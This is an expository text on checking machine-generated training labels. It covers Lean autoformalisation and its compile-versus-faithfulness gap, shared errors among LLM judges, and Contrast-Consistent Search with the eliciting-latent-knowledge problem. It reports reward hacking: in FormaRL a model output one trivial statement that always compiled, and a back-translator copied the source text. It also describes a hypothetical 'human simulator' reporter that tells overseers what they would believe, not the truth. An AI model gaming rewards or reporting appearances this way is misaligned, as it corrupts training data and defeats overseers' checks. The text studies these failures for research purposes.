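The proof checker Lean has a far stricter type system than NELL had. Every expression has a type, such as a whole number, a matrix or a function between two particular sets, and the compiler rejects code that puts an expression where its type doesn't fit. This matters for training because developers train theorem-proving models on large numbers of formal statements. Language models now produce many of these by translating ordinary mathematical text, a task known as autoformalisation. Most work on the task evaluates only whether the translations pass the type check, according to *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026).

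A formal statement can pass a type check and still differ in meaning from the original. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* is not equal to *c<sup>n</sup>*. The code compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

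Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, so trying to prove a translation can expose some mistakes, but not a mistranslation that happens to be true. If a model turns "every prime above 2 is odd" into "some prime above 2 is odd", Lean will accept a correct proof of the weaker claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns that such statements can enter libraries, where later proofs will rely on them as if they were the originals. In its pilot study, 19 per cent of machine translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

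A formal translation can claim more or less than the original statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a collection of hand-translated undergraduate problems, with labels for their errors. Of these, 204 are labeled incorrect: 75 claim more than the original, 55 claim less, 64 are neither stronger nor weaker, and 10 come from a faulty or ambiguous source. The weaker statements are the most likely to be proved, since anything that implies the original claim also implies a weaker one.

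### Compile rate and faithfulness

A Lean translation can compile without being faithful to the original statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The best system in the main comparison was an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 and could search Lean's mathematical library and see the compiler's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent passed the full test.

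Since model judges make mistakes, people also checked their verdicts. Three reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority found real errors in 54 of them. An expert who checked 70 accepted translations found 67 of them faithful. If we correct the judges' result for both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, about 61 per cent of the statements had a faithful translation, still far below the compile rate.

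In one of the 54 errors, the agent left out the assumption that the matrices in a set can be inverted, which a mathematician would take for granted. The set was closed under multiplication and inverses, so it should contain the identity matrix. But Lean's library needs a value for the inverse of every matrix, and uses the zero matrix where no inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the translation without containing the identity. A type check misses the error because every expression has the right type.

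Newer models do much better. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94.3 and 96 per cent of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3 per cent from each. Most of GPT-5.2's rejections seem to be mistaken, since two other model reviewers examined the 54 rejected translations and found a real error in only four. However, one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work, and the reviewers didn't look at the accepted translations. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. For university exercises, then, a statement from one of these models that compiles is probably faithful, but not because it passed the type check.

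Research mathematics is harder to check because the definitions may be new. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. An error in any of the definitions could change what the statement means. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, and some of the code proved intermediate results. But anyone who used the theorems and their code as training data, and checked only that the code compiled, would label some lemmas as main theorems.

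### Training a model to pass the type check

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of letting a model revise its translation until it compiles. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of them passed the test for faithfulness. With compiler feedback it produced 203, and 127 passed. Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but the faithful share of those that compiled fell from 83 to 63 per cent, so successful compilation became weaker evidence that a translation was right. Among runs with feedback, 82.9 per cent of those that took one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements presumably needed more steps, which explains part of the difference. But an agent can also get a translation to compile by dropping the part of the statement that keeps causing errors.

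The effect is more extreme when compiling earns a reward in training. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) trained translators by reinforcement learning, with no correct translations to copy. A translation earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and a language model judged it consistent with the original, and 0 otherwise. When the researchers removed the judge, the model quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem, because it always compiled. When they kept the judge and removed the compiler, the model copied the original English into its answer, which was consistent with the problem but wasn't a formalisation.

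After training with both checks in place, a small open model's first translation passed both for 26 per cent of ProofNet problems, up from 4 per cent. The judge remained the weak point. Huang and colleagues tested several judges on translations they had deliberately damaged, and the one they used for evaluation rejected 79.7 per cent of the damaged ProofNet translations. At that rate, errors often get through if a developer generates eight translations of a problem and keeps any that pass. If all eight are wrong and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge rejects every one with probability 0.797<sup>8</sup>, or about 16 per cent, and at least one wrong translation passes in the other 84 per cent of cases.

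Another way to check the meaning is to translate the Lean code back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. But in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026), the back-translation program sometimes repeated the original word for word, which earned the full reward no matter how bad the Lean code was.

The most reliable automatic test among these studies compares a translation with theorems already known to fit the problem. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) uses Lean to check implications in both directions between the translated statement and a set of auxiliary theorems, so a translation that claims too much or too little should fail. The test's verdicts matched those of experts 98.8 per cent of the time. The test relies on the auxiliary theorems to represent the intended meaning, so each new problem needs its own set, and an error in the set would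 carry over into the verdicts.

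## Agreement between labellers and the effect of shared errors

When several labellers label the same items, we can sometimes calculate how often each one is wrong from how often each pair agrees, without knowing the right answers. But the calculation assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, and it can give very inaccurate results when they don't. This is a serious problem when language models supply the labels, because they often make the same mistakes as one another.

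### Error rates without an answer key

Suppose labellers A and B answer the same yes/no questions and are wrong at rates *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub>. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

> *a*<sub>AB</sub> = (1 − *e*<sub>A</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>B</sub>) + *e*<sub>A</sub>*e*<sub>B</sub> = 1 − *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub> + 2*e*<sub>A</sub>*e*<sub>B</sub>

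One agreement rate isn't enough to find two labellers' error rates. Agreement of 74 per cent fits error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, but it also fits one perfect labeller and one who is wrong 26 per cent of the time. Adding a third labeller, C, solves this because three labellers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown error rates.

The equations are easier to solve if we write *c* = 1 − 2*e* for each labeller, which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. Then 2*a*<sub>AB</sub> − 1 = *c*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>, and likewise for the other pairs, so

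> *c*<sub>A</sub>² = (2*a*<sub>AB</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (2*a*<sub>BC</sub> − 1)

If A, B and C are wrong on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of items, then A and B agree on 74 per cent, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. These three agreement rates are enough to calculate that *c*<sub>A</sub>² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *c*<sub>A</sub> is either 0.8 or −0.8, and A's error rate is either 10 or 90 per cent. The agreement rates would be the same if all three labellers reversed every answer. But if all three do better than chance, A's error rate must be 10 per cent, and the same calculation gives 20 per cent for B and 30 per cent for C.

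### A blind spot common to all three

A shared error is the same mistake made on the same item by two or more labellers. Suppose A, B and C have all picked up the same misconception, which makes all three wrong on 20 per cent of items. On the other 80 per cent they make independent errors at the old rates. Their agreement rates rise to 79.2, 72.8 and 69.6 per cent, and the formula gives these estimates:

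| Labeller | Error rate without the misconception | True error rate with it | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% | 8.8% |
| B | 20% | 36% | 14.6% |
| C | 30% | 44% | 22.3% |

All three labellers have become much worse, but the formula gives each a lower estimated error rate than before because it counts all the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. If all three had been right on those 20 per cent of items, their true error rates would have been 8, 16 and 24 per cent, but they would have agreed just as often, so agreement rates can't distinguish between the two situations.

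We also cannot tell from the calculation that independence has failed, because the three equations still have a sensible solution. A fourth labeller, D, would help a little, because four labellers give six equations for four unknowns. If errors are independent, (2*a*<sub>AB</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>CD</sub> − 1) must equal (2*a*<sub>AC</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>BD</sub> − 1). If D shares the misconception and is wrong on 25 per cent of the other items, the two products are 0.210 and 0.201. With enough items, we could detect this difference and conclude that the errors were not independent. But we would see the same difference if all four labellers had been right on the shared items.

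### Adding rules between categories

Constraints can catch some shared errors that agreement misses. Platanios and colleagues combined agreement with mutual exclusion and subset rules. Their method estimates an error rate for each classifier and a truth value between 0 and 1 for each label. The agreement part is in effect a majority vote that gives more weight to classifiers that seem more reliable.

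Suppose every river classifier labels "Budapest" a river and most city classifiers label it a city. Because the two categories are mutually exclusive, the method can count an error against the river classifiers, even though their agreement alone would suggest that they are right.

Each rule has a penalty for how far it is from being satisfied. Suppose a river classifier gives "Budapest" a score of 0.9, and the method gives "Budapest is a city" a truth value of 0.8 and estimates the classifier's error rate at 0.2. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.5. The method can reduce it by raising its estimate of the classifier's error rate or by lowering the truth value of "Budapest is a city". It searches for the values that minimize the weighted sum of all penalties.

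The method assumes that most classifiers do better than chance, not that their errors are independent. It can still miss shared errors that no constraint contradicts, such as NELL's classification of persistent web cookies as a baked good.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Two came from NELL and had constraints, with six classifiers labelling 553,940 noun phrases. One of these used seven mutually exclusive categories, such as birds, lakes and cities, and the other used 11 categories with subset rules as well. The estimated error rates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier on the first and 3 on the second, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best rival method. (The paper calls its measure a mean but defines it as a sum over classifiers, and its figures for rankings are too large to be means, so these numbers are the published ones divided by six.)

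The other two datasets had no constraints. One used 15 NELL categories, and in the other, classifiers had to match brain scans to passages of a story. The method's estimates were still the most accurate, but its error was only 12 and 5 per cent below that of the best rival, compared with at least a third on the datasets with constraints. This suggests that the constraints helped, but we can't say how much because the researchers didn't also run their method on the constrained datasets without the constraints.

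### What disagreement proves by itself

We can also use the labellers' answers to find a minimum number of errors without assuming anything about how labellers make them. In the example with the shared misconception, A, B and C are unanimous on 60.8 per cent of items and split two to one on the rest. Each split involves at least one error, so the three labellers must have made at least 39.2 errors per 100 items between them, compared with the 108 they actually made.

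Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms, described earlier, are based on this kind of reasoning. If we required 85 per cent accuracy from A, B and C, an alarm would sound because B and C disagree on 30.4 per cent of items. If we required 80 per cent, no alarm would sound, even though the true accuracies are 72, 64 and 56 per cent.

Corrada-Emmanuel gives an example with 25 pairs of chatbot answers, which GPT-4 and the creators of the MT-Bench benchmark had each graded as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. One grader gave only four wins to the first answer and three ties, and the other gave only ten wins to the second answer. If both graders were more than two thirds right on every type of verdict, the answer key could contain at most five wins for the first answer, four ties and 14 wins for the second. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one grader must have missed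 that threshold on at least one type.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stronger result, that the alarm would sound for any required accuracy above 46 per cent, but the published counts don't support this. With six wins for the first answer, 15 for the second and four ties, both graders could have been at least two thirds right on every type of verdict. Either way, the guarantee greatly understates the error, since one grader was right on only about 14 per cent of ties when measured against human experts.

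The example uses only each grader's totals, which can hide disagreement on individual pairs. Two graders might each record ten wins for the first answer and ten ties, yet disagree on every pair. An alarm would detect this only if it compared the verdicts pair by pair. An earlier version, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), applied similar reasoning to three language models that graded a fourth model's arithmetic.

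### When agreement among witnesses supports a claim

Philosophers have studied the same problem in their work on coherence. C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to court testimonies that together justify a verdict, though none would be enough alone. This comparison depends on the witnesses having some credibility to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, one standard objection to coherentism is that for any coherent system of beliefs there may be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it.

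Bovens and Hartmann argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that, other things being equal, coherence raises our confidence in information from independent and partially reliable sources. They call sources independent when each one's report depends only on whether the reported fact is true, and not on other facts or other sources' reports.

The simplest case is several witnesses who all report the same claim. Let *p* be the probability of the claim before anyone speaks. Let *x* be the probability that a witness would report it if it were false, divided by the probability that they would report it if it were true. A witness with *x* = 0 never reports the claim falsely, and a report from one with *x* = 1 is worthless. After *n* independent witnesses have reported the claim, its probability is

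> *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*<sup>*n*</sup>)

If *p* is 10 per cent and *x* is 0.25, one report raises the probability to 31 per cent, two raise it to 64 per cent and three raise it to 88 per cent. If the later witnesses only repeat what the first one said, it stays at 31 per cent. If *x* is 1, it stays at 10 per cent no matter how many witnesses agree. Agreement therefore supports a claim only if the witnesses are at least slightly reliable and at least partly independent.

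Things are less tidy when witnesses report different claims that fit together, as with labels on related questions. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that no ranking of sets of claims by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is also the more probable one, even when the witnesses are equally reliable. Consider two pairs of claims with the following probabilities before any reports:

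| | Both true | One false | Both false | Both true after reports, *x* = 0.1 | Both true after reports, *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 74% | 35% |
| Pair 2 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% | 29% |

Pair 2 ends up more probable when the witnesses are reliable, because its claims tend to be true or false together, but Pair 1 ends up more probable when they are less reliable. So whichever pair we call more coherent is the less probable one at some level of reliability.

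One could object that the comparison is unfair because Pair 1 was more probable to start with. Bovens and Hartmann accept that comparing only pairs with the same starting probability solves the problem for pairs, but they show that the problem recurs for sets of three. In *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, Meijs and Douven (2007) suggest several ways for defenders of coherence to avoid this result and a related one by the philosopher Erik Olsson. For training labels, Bovens and Hartmann's result means that we can't turn a consistency score into a level of confidence unless we know something about how reliable the labellers are.

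### Asking one model repeatedly

The easiest way to get several answers to compare is to ask one model the same question many times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that this comparison doesn't reveal. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and 15 further samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

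One study compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors, which recur across samples, stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

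The researchers then tried to detect the errors with semantic entropy, which groups a model's samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. They scored it by the probability that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Across four models and two datasets, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores largely follow from the definition of self-consistent errors, since the researchers selected them for having no disagreement between samples. But the study does show that a model's samples all agree on a wrong answer often enough for researchers to study these errors.

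A second model helped more. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this low overlap to improve a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. Adding a probe of Llama3.1-70B raised the detection score for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions from 0.83 to 0.88. These probes learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so they relied on an anchor.

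*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the scatter in a model's repeated answers from its average error on each item, using rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. A model's repeated answers to an item scattered almost independently around their average, so averaging them would remove the scatter. But the correlation between different models' average errors across items was 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Averaging across models would therefore leave much of that error in place.

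### Measuring overlap between models

Other studies seem to contradict the figure of 9.6 per cent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure of agreement beyond chance and also found that models make similar mistakes.

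Most of the conflict comes from what the studies count. Imagine two models that each get 80 per cent of 1,000 four-option questions right. They are both wrong on 100 questions, and on 60 of those they choose the same wrong option. All of these figures describe that one set of answers:

| Measure of overlap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60 of 100 questions | 60% |
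| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | 60 of 200 errors | 30% |
| Joint errors compared with independent errors | 100 questions, against 40 expected | 2.5 times |
| Correlation between being wrong | (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.2) | 0.38 |
| Agreement beyond chance | (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues use the measure in the top row, which excludes every question that either model gets right. Tan and colleagues' figure is closer to the measure in the second row, so it falls whenever the second model answers correctly. Their test was also stricter, because Llama had to repeat the error consistently and the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a short list. A second model can therefore catch most of another's self-consistent errors, even though two models that are both wrong often agree.

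Goel and colleagues' measure, in the bottom row, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The chance that both are right or both are wrong is the same as in the three-labeller formula. But two wrong models can choose different answers to a multiple-choice question, so the measure counts a joint error as agreement only when the answers match. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

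Comparing Kim and colleagues' figures with random choice can make the models look more related than they are, because two unrelated models may both pick a wrong option that is much more plausible than the others. This hardly matters to someone training on the labels, since a shared error does the same damage whether it comes from shared training data or a badly worded question.

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for models from the same company. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Overlap in mistakes rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks.

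This overlap affects models used as judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. In one test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 per cent right, compared with 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

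Shared errors also matter when one model trains on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model tended to gain more when its mistakes were less similar to the smaller model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy.

### Panels of judges

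Some training pipelines keep a preference label only when enough model judges agree on it. Studies from 2026 measured how much evidence such panels provide. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as those of

> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 no panel could be worth more than 2.5 independent judges. The formula describes how precisely a panel measures an average, however, and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

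In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten judges to choose the better of two answers. The judges were five small open models, each used with two prompts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

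Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The correlation between strong judges' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between strong and weak judges. Combining six strong judges with five weak ones doubled the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weak judges made far more mistakes, so the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety preferences, where the strong judges had less of an advantage.

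Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. For each item, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

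Kohli's correct answers were the majority verdicts of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. That is less of a concern in mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. (Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these.)

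Chen also proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three labellers are each wrong on 20 of 100 items, and each pair is wrong together on four. Independent errors would overlap this often, so the correlation is zero for every pair. The three may never all be wrong at once, or they may all be wrong on the same four items. The three-labeller formula would give the right error rates in both cases, but the labels would include unanimous mistakes only in the second. In Chen's data, a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3 per cent of problems, less than half the real figure.

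Shared errors can also cancel the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

Labellers share some errors because some questions are hard. If labellers get 2 per cent of easy items and 40 per cent of hard items wrong, and half the items are hard, two otherwise independent labellers will both be wrong on 8 per cent of items. Multiplying their overall error rates of 21 per cent would give only 4.4 per cent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), where models had to interpret their teammates' behaviour, differences in difficulty alone predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as an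 assumption of independence did.

Difficulty explained much less in the studies of judges. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between strong judges barely changed when they allowed for how hard the items were for weaker judges. If people reviewed only the items that look hard, they would therefore miss many shared errors.

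Kohli tried weighting votes by accuracy and combining them with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates and the true labels together. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges directly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does something similar for repeated answers from one model. Under certain conditions it needs no correct labels, but its estimates are more vulnerable to wrong assumptions about the errors. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because agreement is the same whether labellers are all right on an item or all wrong in the same way.

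Checking a modest number of items against human answers can show whether labellers agree because they are right or because they share errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9 per cent of them, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99 per cent. Someone who checked 100 of those unanimous verdicts would expect to find about nine mistakes.

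## A statement and its negation inside one model

Comparing models' answers can't expose a falsehood that all of them repeat. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, an early attempt to get around this by ignoring the answers and searching a model's internal activity for something that behaves like truth. The search relies only on the logical rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

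### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

When a language model processes a text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Burns and colleagues used them in four steps:

1. They wrote out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call the first text *x*<sup>+</sup> and the second *x*<sup>−</sup>. One is true and the other is false.
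2. They ran the model on both texts and recorded the activations at the end of each.
3. They subtracted the average of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts. Without this step, the clearest difference between the two groups would be the last word.
4. They trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number *p*(*x*) between 0 and 1. They treated this number as the probability that the text is true.

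The probe never receives the right answers. Training adjusts its weights to make the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

> *L*<sub>consistency</sub> = [*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))]²
>
> *L*<sub>confidence</sub> = min{*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards it for putting at least one probability near 0.

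| *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) | *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained probe answers a question by averaging *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) and 1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>), and an average above 0.5 counts as "yes". The negation rule can't detect whether "yes" and "no" are reversed, so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the average gave the higher accuracy, which requires the correct answers. They also outlined a way to choose the reading with conjunctions, since "A and B" is false if either part is false. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to remove the need for labeled answers.

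The original tests covered ten sets of questions and six models from 2019 to 2021, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of the question sets, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly gave the right answer 62.8 per cent of the time, or 67.2 per cent after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent.

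The most striking result came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each test question, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that activations can contain better information than the answers. The effect depended on where the researchers looked, however. With activations from the later part of the network, the probe's accuracy also fell, from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent. (The wrong answers may not have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.)

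### Any yes/no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes/no feature of the questions can obey the negation rule perfectly. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to obey it.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters, for example. Now take a probe with *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) = *h* and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) = 1 − *h*. Its two loss terms are

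> *L*<sub>consistency</sub> = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0
>
> *L*<sub>confidence</sub> = min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0

The second term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. The probe's output for the question is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, so it gets a perfect score while indicating whether the number of letters is even.

A probe like this exists for each of the 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to answer 1,000 yes/no questions, because the negation rule, like the rule about the four cities, doesn't link the answers to different questions.

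A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give whatever answers we choose without changing its loss, provided the confidence term is corrected to reward probabilities near 1 as well as those near 0. Wherever the probe's answer differs from ours, we replace both of its probabilities *p* with 1 − *p*. This changes the sign of *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) + *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) − 1 but not its square, so the consistency term stays the same. The corrected confidence term also stays the same.

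These theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or even that a linear probe could compute the same function. What training finds depends on how salient each feature of the inputs is, which here means how widely the activations vary with it. Truth might be the most salient feature that satisfies the rule, but the loss can't guarantee that.

### Inserted words and a character's opinion

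Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features irrelevant to the right answer. In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the texts and "Shed" to the other half, at random, and trained 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. On activations from DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes identified the inserted word every time.

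A probe that detected only "Banana" would break the negation rule, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get the same probability. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how a probe could still track the added word. A model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether a text has either "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". For a review followed by "Banana", this feature is on in the "positive" text and off in the "negative" one. For a review followed by "Shed", it is the other way round. The feature therefore obeys the negation rule on every pair, but it indicates only which word the researchers added. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove it, because it is on in half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones.

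The second experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The text introduced her as an expert and then gave her a randomly chosen opinion, that the review was positive or that it was negative. The probes generally learned to predict her opinion instead of the reviewer's. One mention of her opinion was enough with Chinchilla, but FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, needed several before the effect was clear. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe might only be detecting whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the text, so these results don't prove that either model represents what Alice believes.

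A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the examples showed that Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts but performed well on the others.

The size of these effects varies between models. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on smaller open models, the probe's accuracy on Mistral-7B was 53 per cent with random words and 56 per cent with Alice's stated opinion. In the second case, only a few of the probes had learned her opinion, so most had failed in some other way. They couldn't reproduce the result for her unstated opinion on any of the three models they tried. Stress tests from 2026, described in the next section, also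 include this probe.

In both Mistral experiments, a probe trained on the correct answers still worked, and was 94 per cent accurate with the random words and 85 per cent accurate with Alice's stated opinion. The activations therefore contained information about the reviews, but training without labels often produced a probe that tracked something else.

### A labeller that reports what people believe

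A person could easily notice and remove an inserted word. It is much harder to deal with a labeller that reports what people would believe instead of what is true. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described this problem a year before Burns and colleagues published their method.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict the picture correctly, the system must have represented the tampering in some form. A kind of reporter called the direct translator would use that information and answer "no". Another kind, called the human simulator,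 would work out what a person would conclude from the video and answer "yes".

On any question that people can answer correctly, the two reporters give the same answer, so training on those questions can't distinguish between them. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

Consistency checks don't separate them either. The human simulator marks "the diamond is in the room" true and "the diamond is not in the room" false. It also marks "the thief has the diamond" false, as mutual exclusion requires, and "the diamond is in the building" true. These answers fit together because they all describe one possible situation, though not the real one. A check could catch a labeller that copied people's occasional contradictions, but not one that copied a misconception that fits with everything else people believe.

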